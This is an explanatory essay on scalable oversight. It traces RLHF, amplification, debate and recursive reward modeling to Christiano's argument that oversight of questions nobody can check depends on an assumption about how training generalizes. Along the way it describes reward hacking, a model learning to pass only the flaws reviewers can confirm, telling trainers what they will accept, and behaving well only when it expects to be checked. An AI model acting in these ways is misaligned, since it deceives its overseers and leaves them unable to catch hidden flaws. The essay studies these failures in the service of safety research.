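# The argument that every scalable oversight scheme rests on a generalization assumption

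## What is scalable oversight, and how does a training signal work?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on work people cannot judge well unaided, usually by having other AI systems help with the judging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as making good use of limited human oversight in training. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues had defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Between the two definitions, the concern shifted from scarce human time to insufficient human ability.

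According to one argument, AI help lets human judges evaluate harder work, but there is still a limit to what they can reliably judge. Beyond that limit, the argument goes, a model's behavior depends on how its training generalizes to cases that nobody could score. Evaluating this argument requires understanding how human judgments shape a model during training.

### How people's judgments train a model

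Developers first train a language model on a large body of text and then adjust it according to what people think of its answers. The second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested its basic method on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watched two clips of the system's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. The main system practiced on its own, and the training algorithm adjusted it toward behavior the reward model scored highly. These three steps ran at the same time, so people kept judging the system's latest behavior.

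The reward model works by giving each clip a score. If two clips score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit the choices people made. A score is therefore only an estimate, based on those choices, of what a person would prefer.

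The method needs little human feedback. Christiano and colleagues gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. They wanted a method for tasks that people can recognize when done well but cannot necessarily demonstrate. They called the person making the comparisons the "human overseer", and the word is still used. Here an overseer is the person, with or without AI helpers, whose judgments score a model's outputs in training. The training signal is the set of scores or labels used to change the model. Humans never see most of that signal, because the reward model predicts what the overseer would have chosen for the other 99% of interactions.

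The reward model's guess can be badly wrong. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that the reward model overrated. New human comparisons can correct this kind of error, as long as the humans can tell that the agent is playing badly.

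### When the model knows more than the judge

Bad code is harder to spot than a bad game of Atari. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors from OpenAI's training pool review model-written programs in which other contractors had planted bugs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques. The bugs were subtle by design, and McAleese and colleagues grant that better reviewers surely exist, so the comparison does not measure the best that people can do. But these were the people whose ratings trained ChatGPT. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", and each of those ratings pushed training toward a faulty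 answer.

Careless mistakes do less harm than consistent ones because they average out over enough comparisons. Christiano and colleagues accounted for them by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. If judges make the same mistake every time, the reward model learns it like any other pattern in their choices, and the main model then earns reward for answers that contain it. Ansh, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, adds that learning from labels relies heavily on a labeler more capable than the model, so plain supervision should get worse as models improve.

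### Is judging easier than producing?

RLHF can train a model past its judges' own skill only if judging is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that this holds "for many tasks we want to solve". The reasoning is that a producer has to search many possibilities, while a judge looks at one. Their example is finding a route that visits every town on a map exactly once and returns to the start. Finding the route can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed route only requires ticking off the towns. Most mathematicians believe this gap is real for a large class of problems, though nobody has proved it.

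There is some evidence that language models share the advantage. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. On all but a few problems, each model agreed with human graders on a larger share of steps than it had got right. A model that approved every step would agree with the graders exactly as often as its steps were right, so the result shows that the models caught some of their errors, but not that they judged reliably.

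The assumption also has clear exceptions. Leike and colleagues note that checking whether "yes" is the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is the same task as answering it. They argue that checking becomes easier than answering again if the overseer also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to follow than to devise. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points to questions with many acceptable answers, where producing one can be easier than judging someone else's borderline answer.

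In open-source software, for example, AI-written reports of security flaws are "easy to generate" and "hard to process", according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer because nonsense can be spotted quickly. Some work can't be checked exactly. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes that choosing among essays or research plans by a rough sense of quality raises the average but does not guarantee that any one choice is correct.

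### Three ways to strengthen the overseer

Most proposals for scalable oversight give the overseer more help as models improve, to try to keep the overseer's ability to judge work ahead of the models' ability to produce it. In amplification, an overseer answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving the parts to copies of a model. Developers then train the model to imitate the answers from this slower process, and repeat both steps with the improved model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes this procedure.

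Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, which first uses human feedback to train AI assistants on narrow tasks, such as summarizing a plot or checking how someone ran an experiment. The assistants then help people judge the next, more capable system.

Debate trains two models to argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. The judge's verdict determines which model gets the reward, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

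None of the three has much of a track record in practice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) judges the evidence for debate to be mostly theoretical, and *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using protocols of this kind in production. Laboratories use simpler methods. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that an AI reviewer at OpenAI reads every proposed change to the company's code, and people decide what to do with its comments.

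### Generalization and inductive bias

Generalization is how a model behaves on cases that were not in its training. The standard small example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and tries to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, against a wall. The rules "go to the coin" and "go right" both fit that training perfectly. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

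Nothing in the training data favored one rule over the other, so the preference must have come from inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one of several models that fit the training data equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's general point that agreement with the observed cases is never enough to pick out one generalization. A learner without inductive bias could only repeat its examples.

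Neural networks tend to prefer simple rules, but researchers know some of the conditions under which they learn more complicated ones. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network keeps to a simple shortcut until it has seen enough data for a more complicated rule's better predictions to outweigh its added complexity. The kind of data matters too. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, the agent learned to go for the coin, even in parts of the level where no coin had appeared during training.

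This result is encouraging because a modest number of informative cases determined behavior far outside the range they covered. But it depends on a scorer who knows where the coin is.

### Checkable and uncheckable questions

Suppose a model writes changes to a company's software, and a human reviewer judges whether each change contains a security flaw. The reviewer is the overseer, and the reviewer's verdicts are the training signal.

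The first change pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so visitors can type commands of their own. This is SQL injection, a textbook error, and the reviewer sees it without help. Real reviewers don't always catch such errors. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people, most of them software developers, a change with one of two planted flaws, either SQL injection or a missing check that let users gain by entering a negative quantity. Those who missed the flaw were then told that the change contained one, but not what kind it was or where.

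| Planted flaw | Reviewers | Found it unaided | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

A warning that doesn't say what is wrong is about the weakest help an assistant can give. An assistant can also name the line and the fault, which is the help the reviewer needs with the second change in the example. That change should open files only inside a folder called /safedir, but it tests only whether the requested path begins with those characters, and the reviewer misses the fault. When McAleese and colleagues gave CriticGPT the same task, it pointed out that a neighboring folder named /safedir-private would also pass the test. After reading the comment, the reviewer can create such a folder and try it.

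He needs to try it, because critics also report bugs that do not exist. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that people want AI help where their own judgment is weak, but need judgment to tell whether the help is sound. The file-path flaw avoids this problem because the reviewer can test the claim without trusting whoever made it. Much security work seems to be like this. Outside firms examined a subset of the flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reported in open-source code and confirmed 90.8% of them, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026).

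The third change adds a random-number generator, which the software needs for making secret keys. The generator relies on two fixed constants. If whoever picked them derived one from the other using a secret number, that person can predict the keys. The constants look the same either way, and no computer the reviewer could hire can recover the secret number from them. (Cryptographers publicly raised this suspicion about a generator that the American standards institute NIST published in 2006 and withdrew in 2014.) An assistant that happens to have the secret number could prove the flaw by producing it, but one without it can't help, and no test the reviewer can run will show that there is no secret number. He could adopt a sensible policy of refusing unexplained constants, but a rigged change and an honest one would still get the same score, low if he refuses them and high if he accepts them.

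A checkable question is one on which the overseers, with all the help they have, can tell a right answer from a wrong one with an amount of effort that is feasible at least sometimes in training. The first two changes raise checkable questions, and the third raises an uncheckable one. Whether a question is checkable depends on the overseers as well as the question. Without an assistant, for example, the file-path flaw would be uncheckable for this reviewer. An uncheckable question can still have an answer. The constants are either rigged or not, and the model that chose them may have represented which is true.

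The words "at least sometimes" matter because a reward model can apply what it learns from a few verdicts to many cases. Verdicts take a lot of work. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a GitHub and Microsoft project that began with thousands of raw AI findings and ended with 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Trębacz and colleagues had the same problem when they measured their reviewer against issues that people had already confirmed. If the reviewer raised a new issue, the test could not score it until another person had looked into it.

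Suppose a model has trained for a long time on this reviewer's verdicts and has learned to write changes that pass. That record fits both "write code with no flaws" and "write code with no flaws that the reviewer can confirm". The two rules agree on every change he can score correctly, but they differ on the constants.

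## What exactly does the argument claim?

The reviewer cannot score the two constants correctly, so he cannot use them to teach the model which rule he wants. According to the argument, every overseer eventually faces questions it cannot score correctly, however much help it has. The argument has six steps, which use "policy" to mean a rule that fixes what a model outputs for each input.

1. A score tracks the right answer only on checkable questions.
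2. Once models are capable enough, some of the questions that matter are uncheckable.
3. Some policies earn equal scores on every checkable question but give different answers to the rest.
4. So inductive bias, and not the training signal, settles how the model behaves on the uncheckable questions.
5. So anyone who trusts the model on those questions relies on a generalization assumption, which is that a model trained on checkable questions behaves as intended on uncheckable ones.
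6. So work on oversight only moves the boundary between checkable and uncheckable questions. What remains is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has represented and uses for its predictions.

Steps 1 to 3 are premises. Steps 4 and 5, about inductive bias and trust, follow from them with one small correction. Step 6, about oversight work, needs further premises.

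### From the premises to the generalization assumption

Step 1 is nearly true by definition, but it treats overseers' ability to judge a model's work as all-or-nothing, when it comes in degrees. A reviewer who judges a certain kind of flaw correctly only 60% of the time still pushes the model toward sound code if the mistakes are random. Overseers' mistakes matter mainly when they follow a pattern that a model could learn.

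Step 2 is a forecast. It would turn out false if well-equipped overseers could always check the questions people care about.

Step 3 is easy to satisfy in a weak sense, because changing any policy's answer to one uncheckable question produces a different policy with the same scores on the checkable ones. Most such changes are arbitrary, and no learning method is likely to produce them. The argument needs at least one rival policy that training could plausibly produce, and the usual candidate is saying whatever the trainer will accept. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that even flawless training answers don't favor telling the truth over saying what the questioner believes is true.

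If such a rival exists, scores on checkable questions cannot separate it from the intended policy. The overseers may not score uncheckable questions at all, or they may score answers by how plausible and consistent they seem. By step 1, such scores do not track the right answer. If the two policies tie on these questions as well, something other than the signal has to break the tie, and whatever breaks it is, by definition, inductive bias.

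Sometimes, though, the scores favor the wrong answer. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, an explainer from a training program for alignment researchers, gives the example of a model that predicts Bob will refuse ice cream. The true explanation is that Bob refuses every third day. An overseer with no record of Bob's habits may be more convinced by the explanation that Bob refuses on cold days and today is cold. Rewarding that explanation trains the model to give it. In this case the signal does determine the model's behavior, so step 4 is accurate only where the scores tie. Step 5 still holds, because in both cases the signal gives no reason to expect right answers.

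Step 4 also leaves the overseers some influence. In the CoinRun experiments, scattering coins over part of each level changed which rule the agent learned. Choosing different checkable questions might likewise change how a model answers uncheckable ones, though no choice can rule out a rival rule that gives the same answers to all the checkable questions.

Anyone who relies on the model's answers to uncheckable questions must therefore assume that training produced the intended policy. The assumption may be true, and there may be good evidence for it, perhaps from studying how the model computes its answers. But a high score on checkable questions is not evidence for it, because the rival policy earns the same score.

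### Christiano's "Inaccessible Information"

The argument's main source is *Inaccessible Information*, an essay Paul Christiano published in June 2020. He begins with a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. Its developers can compare each prediction with what she says. To predict well, the model may represent what Alice is thinking, but its developers can't check a claim about her thoughts. The model also has no ready way to put those thoughts into words, since it was trained only to predict her speech.

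Christiano counts information as accessible if people can check it directly, using other accessible information if necessary. Being able to check it even once during training is enough. Information can also be accessible by transfer, which happens when the simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides additional information. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, gives the example of a model trained to predict what happens in a day that also succeeds at predicting what happens in a month.

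Formally, accessible information is the smallest set that is closed under checking and transfer. The set starts with what people can check unaided. It then grows to include whatever people can check using information already in the set, and whatever else the simplest model of that information provides, until there is nothing left to add. All other information is inaccessible.

A checkable question is roughly one that people can settle by Christiano's direct checking. Transfer also makes the answers to uncheckable questions accessible when the generalization assumption holds, so inaccessible information covers only the uncheckable questions on which it fails. Christiano did not claim to know how many such questions there are. He called transfer "kind of dicey" and was unsure whether it would work for forecasts a year ahead. He thought it unlikely to work for Alice's thoughts, because a model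 would need extra machinery to translate its representation of them into a description people can understand.

A commenter on the essay objected to counting transfer at all, since the simplest model that answers checkable questions might give misleading answers to uncheckable ones. Christiano replied that he meant only correct transfer. If a model reports that Neptune weighs 100 kilograms, Neptune's weight has not become accessible, because the answer has to be right or at least be real evidence about the weight. The commenter responded that transfer is then of little use. Unless people know that a model has transferred correctly, they can't tell its correct answers from misleading ones, so they have no reason to trust either.

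The objection doesn't refute the definition, but it shows that the definition is of little use to an overseer. Whether information is accessible by transfer depends on what the model does, not on what people have reason to believe about it. A model could answer every uncheckable question correctly while its overseers had no good grounds for trusting it. The argument therefore needs a separate step about trust after the one about inductive bias.

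### Why uncheckable questions would matter

Most of Christiano's essay supports step 2. He lists pairs of questions in which the first is easy to check and the second is the one people care about. People can read a financial statement, but it may not show how much money they really have. They can see what is on their computer screen without knowing whether someone has broken into the computer. They can tell whether an argument convinces them, but a convincing argument may still be wrong.

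People could try to rely only on the checkable question in each pair. Christiano replies by imagining a company that makes every decision by testing two options and keeping whichever scores better on an easily measured outcome. The company would use up everything it did not measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, and it would do no useful research. He expects people who rely only on checkable facts to lose out in the same way to AI systems that use everything they have learned.

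Such systems would be dangerous if they pursued goals of their own. Christiano notes that helping people flourish requires access to one particular fact, how well things are really going for them, but a system can pursue a harmful long-term goal if any goal that rewards gaining influence is accessible. An example is a reward total that the system learned to predict over minutes and can extend to years.

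There are two ways to resist this step. One is to hope that people can justify most important conclusions by explicit reasoning, or that good measurable stand-ins exist for what they value. Christiano was skeptical that this would last but did not know how soon it would fail. The other came from a commenter, who doubted that "What is Alice thinking?" has a single true answer. If it doesn't, the model has no honest report to give, and people should ask for a useful description of Alice instead. This objection makes the problem smaller but does not remove it, because some questions, such as whether a machine part has a hidden crack, have definite answers.

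In the essay's last section, Christiano says he does not find it very plausible that amplification or debate alone could be a complete solution. He expects there to be some inaccessible knowledge that amplification never produces, and a model trained to imitate its answers would then lack that knowledge too. But at the time he knew of no approach that did better, and he still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy available. The essay is also more tentative than the six steps, since Christiano calls his argument informal and sees a reasonable chance that one of its gaps contains a solution.

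### Flint's reply

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) restates the problem with an example from astronomy. People in a hypothetical world have machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. They train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts positions many days ahead. They then want it to explain in words why the planets move as they do. They can check its predictions against the sky, but they have no correct explanation against which to check the ones it gives. If they reward explanations for being short and plausible, they may get a model that is merely good at sounding plausible.

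The example understates what people could check. If the model stated Newton's laws, people could use them to calculate orbits and compare the results with observations. People can often check a short theory with many consequences even if they could never have invented it. Christiano was not worried about scientific hypotheses, because they are usually very simple. He was more worried about knowledge that resembles intuition, such as a programmer's sense that some code will be hard to maintain. The programmer developed that sense over years and may have no evidence for it except that it has usually been right.

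Flint draws a broader conclusion than Christiano did. In machine learning, developers define a large space of possible policies, choose a way to score them and search for one that scores well. He compares this to a chopstick factory where one department makes chopsticks of every shape and another returns only a score for each. He argues that people have to look inside a model and understand how it works to know whether it is honest. He would rather people designed AI systems from principles they understand, as engineers do with airplanes and microwave ovens.

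Christiano answered that search was badly outperforming design in AI and that there was no record of competitive designs to imitate. He thought design might catch up if AI systems did the designing. Another commenter doubted that design would avoid the problem. Even if engineers understand every part of a system when they switch it on, the system could then read a book and learn from it through its own learning process. The engineers may understand what it learned no better than they understand a trained network.

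Flint's proposal therefore does not refute the first five steps for any system that people train by scoring its outputs. He disputes that people have to build AI that way.

### How this differs from deployment shift

Deployment shift is the difference between the inputs a model receives in training and those it receives in use. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, this shift led the agents to run past it. Anyone watching could still see whether an agent had reached the coin, so the researchers could score the new behavior. Overseers in that position can retrain the model.

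The random-number generator has the opposite problem, because the reviewer can't tell whether its constants are rigged even when there is no deployment shift. The reviewer may have scored a thousand generators during training, all in the same programming language and each with its own pair of unexplained constants, so another one would resemble the training examples.

| | Input resembles the training inputs | Input differs from the training inputs |
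|---|---|---|
| Checkable question | SQL injection in familiar code | A CoinRun level with the coin in a new place |
| Uncheckable question | One more pair of unexplained constants | Unexplained constants in software of a new kind |

Both problems can occur at once. If developers train a model to predict a day ahead and then ask it about next year, the question is unlike those in training, and nobody can check the answer before training ends.

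The distinction matters because developers usually address deployment shift by collecting examples of the new inputs and scoring the model's answers to them. This does not work for uncheckable questions, because collecting more examples does not tell developers which answers are right.

### Doesn't all machine learning rely on generalization?

Every trained model relies on generalization. A spam filter, for example, is useful only because it works on messages nobody has labeled. The argument might therefore seem like a trivial complaint about oversight.

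Developers can test how well a spam filter generalizes by training it on some labeled messages and counting its mistakes on others they held out. If the filter misclassifies 50 of 1,000 held-out messages, and those messages are a random sample, its true error rate is probably within about 1.5 percentage points of 5%. When spammers change their methods, the developers can label a new batch and test the filter again.

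Nobody can run this test on uncheckable questions, because counting mistakes requires knowing the right answers. Testing the model on more checkable questions does not help either. Let H be the hypothesis that the reviewer's model learned to write code with no flaws, and let R be the hypothesis that it learned to write code with no flaws that he can confirm. Let D be its record on checkable questions. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives

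P(H | D) / P(R | D) = [P(D | H) / P(D | R)] × [P(H) / P(R)].

The two policies produce the same record D on checkable questions, so P(D | H) equals P(D | R), and the test doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses. This holds however large the test set is, although a large one can rule out a careless model.

Developers can still get indirect evidence about the generalization assumption. Some uncheckable questions become checkable later, such as when a forecast comes true after a year or someone leaks the secret number behind the constants. Developers could then compare the answer with what the model had told them. They could also run experiments in which a weak judge trains a model on questions the judge can't answer but an expert can. But both kinds of evidence would come only from questions that somebody eventually answered, and those may differ from the questions that nobody ever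 answers.

Human reasoning can also rely on untested generalization. Another commenter on Christiano's essay often thought about solving alignment by approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time, and acknowledged that this is a claim about how well human reasoning transfers over long periods. So an oversight scheme can't be dismissed merely because it rests on a generalization assumption. Its supporters need to give reasons other than the training score for believing the assumption.

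### What step 6 adds

Step 6 depends on five more premises. Even if every trained model rests on a generalization assumption, oversight work might do more than move a boundary, and the remaining problem might not be about eliciting knowledge.

It assumes that the model knows the answers, which accurate predictions do not guarantee. A commenter on Flint's reply pointed out that ancient people could predict positions in the sky, so a model that predicts the planets need not have discovered Newton's laws. Likewise, the model that chose the two constants may have copied them from a document without representing whether they are rigged. An honest model could then report only that it doesn't know, so the overseers would have to investigate the constants on their own.

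Honest reports would also have to give people enough information to act on. A model may represent things that people have no concept of. *Introduction to inaccessible information* describes a hypothetical case in which exotic nanobots are making Alice ill and her doctors have no idea such things exist. The model may then report only that she is sick. According to the explainer, Christiano thinks this kind of information loss may be tolerable as long as people can still learn the consequences they care about, such as what will happen to Alice.

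Step 6 also assumes that people can't trust a model without a general method for learning everything it knows. The same explainer lists some possible alternatives to such a method. Developers might find ways of building models that are easy to understand from the inside, a checkable property that guarantees acceptable behavior, or a training method that steers models away from unacceptable behavior. The explainer warns that the guarantees might only be probable. For example, tools might establish with 99% confidence that a model has a property that almost certainly makes it safe.

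The word "only" in step 6 adds the premise that making more questions checkable does not improve the model's behavior on the rest. The scattered coins in CoinRun give some reason to doubt this, since they changed the agent's behavior well outside the area they covered. Stronger oversight might similarly teach a model to write sound code in general, including code no reviewer can assess, but it might also teach the model more precisely what reviewers can assess.

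Finally, the argument requires that some important questions remain uncheckable even when overseers have help. If a practical scheme made every important question checkable, the boundary would disappear. Christiano doubts that amplification or debate could do this alone. When a commenter asked him for examples of knowledge that amplification would never produce, he named the question of how far an action puts people in a good position to flourish over the long term. The answer depends on which technologies will prove valuable, what the political situation is and whether anyone is manipulating the people who are asking. A model may judge these matters using internal features that training kept because they worked, and splitting the question into parts may never reveal those features.

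## Where do amplification and recursive reward modeling stop supplying a signal?

Splitting a question into parts gives a useful training signal only if someone can answer the parts and combine the answers. Amplification and recursive reward modeling both depend on this. Amplification trains a model to imitate the combined answer, while recursive reward modeling uses that answer to decide what to reward.

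### The amplification loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. People's unaided judgments of such designs may be poor, and it takes about ten years to find out how well a system has worked. Amplification would go as follows:

1. A person splits the question into parts, such as which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each.
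2. Copies of the current model answer the parts.
3. The person combines the answers into a verdict, deciding along the way how much extra usefulness is worth the extra cost.
4. The verdict becomes a training target. A new model learns to give it directly in response to the original question, without splitting anything. This step is distillation.
5. The new model replaces the old one, and the loop repeats.

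*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* summarizes the loop as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where H is the person and A[n] is the model after n rounds.

The model can start out answering at random. At first it learns only the answers that the person can give alone. The person can then use those answers to build slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy, the next model still has something to learn from them.

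A person is too slow to split every training question and combine the answers, so Christiano and colleagues train another model to predict how the person would do it. That model then produces the training targets in the person's place. The scheme therefore relies on generalization even before distillation, because the targets come from a prediction of what the person would have done.

They tested the loop on five artificial problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one problem, the model sees a fixed rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find where it is after 20 shuffles, the algorithm asks where it is after 10, and then where an item starting there would be after another 10. The model learned all five problems almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm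 per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

So the loop can work without anyone supplying the answers to the hard questions. But the researchers designed the method of splitting questions for each problem, and the algorithm automatically received the correct answer when it asked for a basic fact, such as where a single shuffle sends an item. The experiment therefore left out the mistakes people might make in splitting questions or supplying facts. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether people can split interesting real-world problems.

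### Distillation to questions nobody has split

A distilled model is useful because it answers new questions without running the slow process behind it. Its training questions therefore have to represent the questions people will ask and every subquestion that comes up in answering them. Christiano and colleagues chose their artificial questions to meet this requirement, but for realistic tasks they leave it to the system's designer to choose suitable questions.

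Hubinger points out that a model trained to imitate the ideal process, a vast tree of people consulting one another, is certain to reproduce it only if the model is a perfect predictor trained on all possible inputs. That would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. With anything less, inductive bias affects what the model does on inputs it wasn't trained on. The model may also learn shortcuts that treat a question as a whole instead of reasoning the way the tree does. Christiano and colleagues consider these shortcuts important because splitting a problem is often an inefficient way to solve it. But a shortcut that matches the tree's answers on the training questions may not match them on other questions.

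This gap comes mostly from deployment shift. If developers doubt a model's verdict on a new city's transit plans, they can split the question fully into subquestions and compare the resulting answer with the verdict. They can also do this for a random sample of new questions and count the disagreements. This takes time and may miss rare failures, but the tree of subquestions still provides an answer to compare against.

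Checking a sample would not expose a model that behaves well only when it expects to be checked. Hubinger describes a version of amplification in which a person, helped by the previous model, regularly inspects the new one for deception. He warns that even an overseer stronger than the model might miss the deception if hiding it is easier than finding it.

### When the parts are wrong

Comparing a model with the tree is useful only if the tree's answers are right. Suppose the overseer splits a question into three parts, splits each part into three more, and continues for four levels. The tree then ends in 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 questions that nobody splits further, called leaves. If each leaf has a 1% chance of a wrong answer and the errors are independent, the chance that all 81 are right is

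0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44.

The final answer may still be right when a leaf is wrong. If one transit design costs twice as much as the other, a small error in estimating its maintenance costs won't change which is cheaper. But when every leaf must be right for the final answer to be right, 99% reliability on each leaf is not enough to make the answer reliable.

Repetition can correct random errors. A majority vote among three independent attempts at each leaf is wrong only when at least two attempts are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. This triples the work and raises the chance that all 81 leaves are right to about 98%.

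Now suppose that one leaf asks whether the constants in the random-number generator are rigged. Nobody can tell, so voting doesn't help. If people lean toward the wrong answer, more votes make the result worse:

| Chance that one attempt is wrong | Majority of 3 is wrong | Majority of 101 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | almost never |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 98% |

The calculation also assumes the voters make their mistakes independently. Copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated experts.

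Distillation also adds errors. In the shuffling problem, the trained model was always somewhat less accurate than the process it imitated. That process relied on the model's answers to questions one level shallower, and it was slightly less accurate than those answers because it needed several of them to be right at once. The losses were small enough for the loop to succeed, but the basic facts at the bottom of the question trees were always correct.

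### Summarizing books in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split up a task in which the answers to the smallest subtasks could be wrong. A program cut each book, usually a novel, into short sections. A model summarized the sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers wrote sample summaries and compared the model's attempts, judging each one only against the text the model had summarized, so nobody had to read a whole book to train the model. Training on whole books directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

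To test the result, the researchers had two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. The labelers wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for over 15%. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the human average was much higher. Whole-book summaries scored well below summaries of individual pieces, because mistakes at each level carried over into the final text.

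One result was encouraging for distillation. Models trained only on the opening sections of books and on combining their summaries did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. It probably helped that the tasks at different levels are very similar. The comparison may also overstate how well the narrower training works, because training on every level went badly, and the last model trained that way was noticeably worse than the one before it.

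The model also made a mistake that voting would probably not have fixed. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Other copies reading the same passage would likely make the same mistake, and a labeler who saw nothing else might accept it. Anyone who read the chapter could check the summary, but splitting the text removed the context the labeler needed to do so. Showing the labeler more of the chapter would solve the problem.

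Wu and colleagues describe another kind of loss, which giving one leaf more context would not fix. A theme such as love or resentment may build up through small details across a whole book, each too minor to appear in its chapter's summary. The theme then never reaches the top of the tree, even if every summary fairly represents the text below it.

### Obstructions

A person who reads the whole book can notice the theme, so a better way of splitting the task might still work. Christiano uses the word "obstruction" for limits that an amplification procedure cannot get past. An obstruction divides all the policies that developers could train into a weaker group and a stronger group, such that amplifying a weaker policy never produces one as good as any of the stronger ones. Repeating the loop then doesn't help, because every round starts and ends in the weaker group.

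Christiano gives the example of writing a very good textbook on general relativity with people who have never encountered calculus and who each work for only one day. Any one of them may be unable to learn the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who together would have to write correctly about a theory none of them understands. He thought this sounded hard but did not claim it was impossible.

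Trained intuition may create a similar obstruction. A model trained on millions of loan records might predict who will fail to repay from thousands of small cues, each weak on its own. A person could split the question into parts about income, debts and employment, but those parts cover only the cues people know to ask about. This hardly matters for loans, because developers can wait to see who repays and train on the results directly. The obstruction matters for the argument when no such outcome is available, as with Christiano's question of whether an action leaves people in a good position to flourish over the long term.

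Today's language models don't start out answering at random, so they can use their intuition to answer questions at the leaves of the tree. For example, a copy of the model could estimate the risk of a loan. This removes part of the obstruction, but the overseer has to accept an answer that nobody can check. Whether the copy gives its best estimate or one that merely sounds reasonable depends on how its own training generalized.

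Some questions are hard to break down because their subquestions lead back to the original question. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of how to solve climate change. Answering that may require answering complex economic questions, which may require predicting the effects of climate change.

An obstruction does not necessarily make a model dishonest, because a model that faithfully imitates a tree of people gives the answers the tree would give, including mistakes and admissions of ignorance. Hubinger therefore treats "intuitive flashes of insight" that such trees cannot reproduce as a threat to amplification's usefulness. Systems trained in other ways might have these insights, and people who relied on amplification would then fall behind. Christiano likewise worried most about missing knowledge of how to act effectively,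 such as how to make accurate predictions. He worried less about missing detail on human values, because an agent with a basic grasp of them could keep people in control and learn the rest later.

### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a form of amplification that replaces imitation with reward. They imagine training a system to write fantasy novels. People would take too long to read and judge every draft, so they first train assistants to summarize plots, check grammar, trace how characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants with ordinary feedback.

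A person then uses the assistants' reports to score drafts, and those scores train a reward model, which is used to train the writing system. As each finished system helps people judge the next, people leave more of the detailed judging to the assistants.

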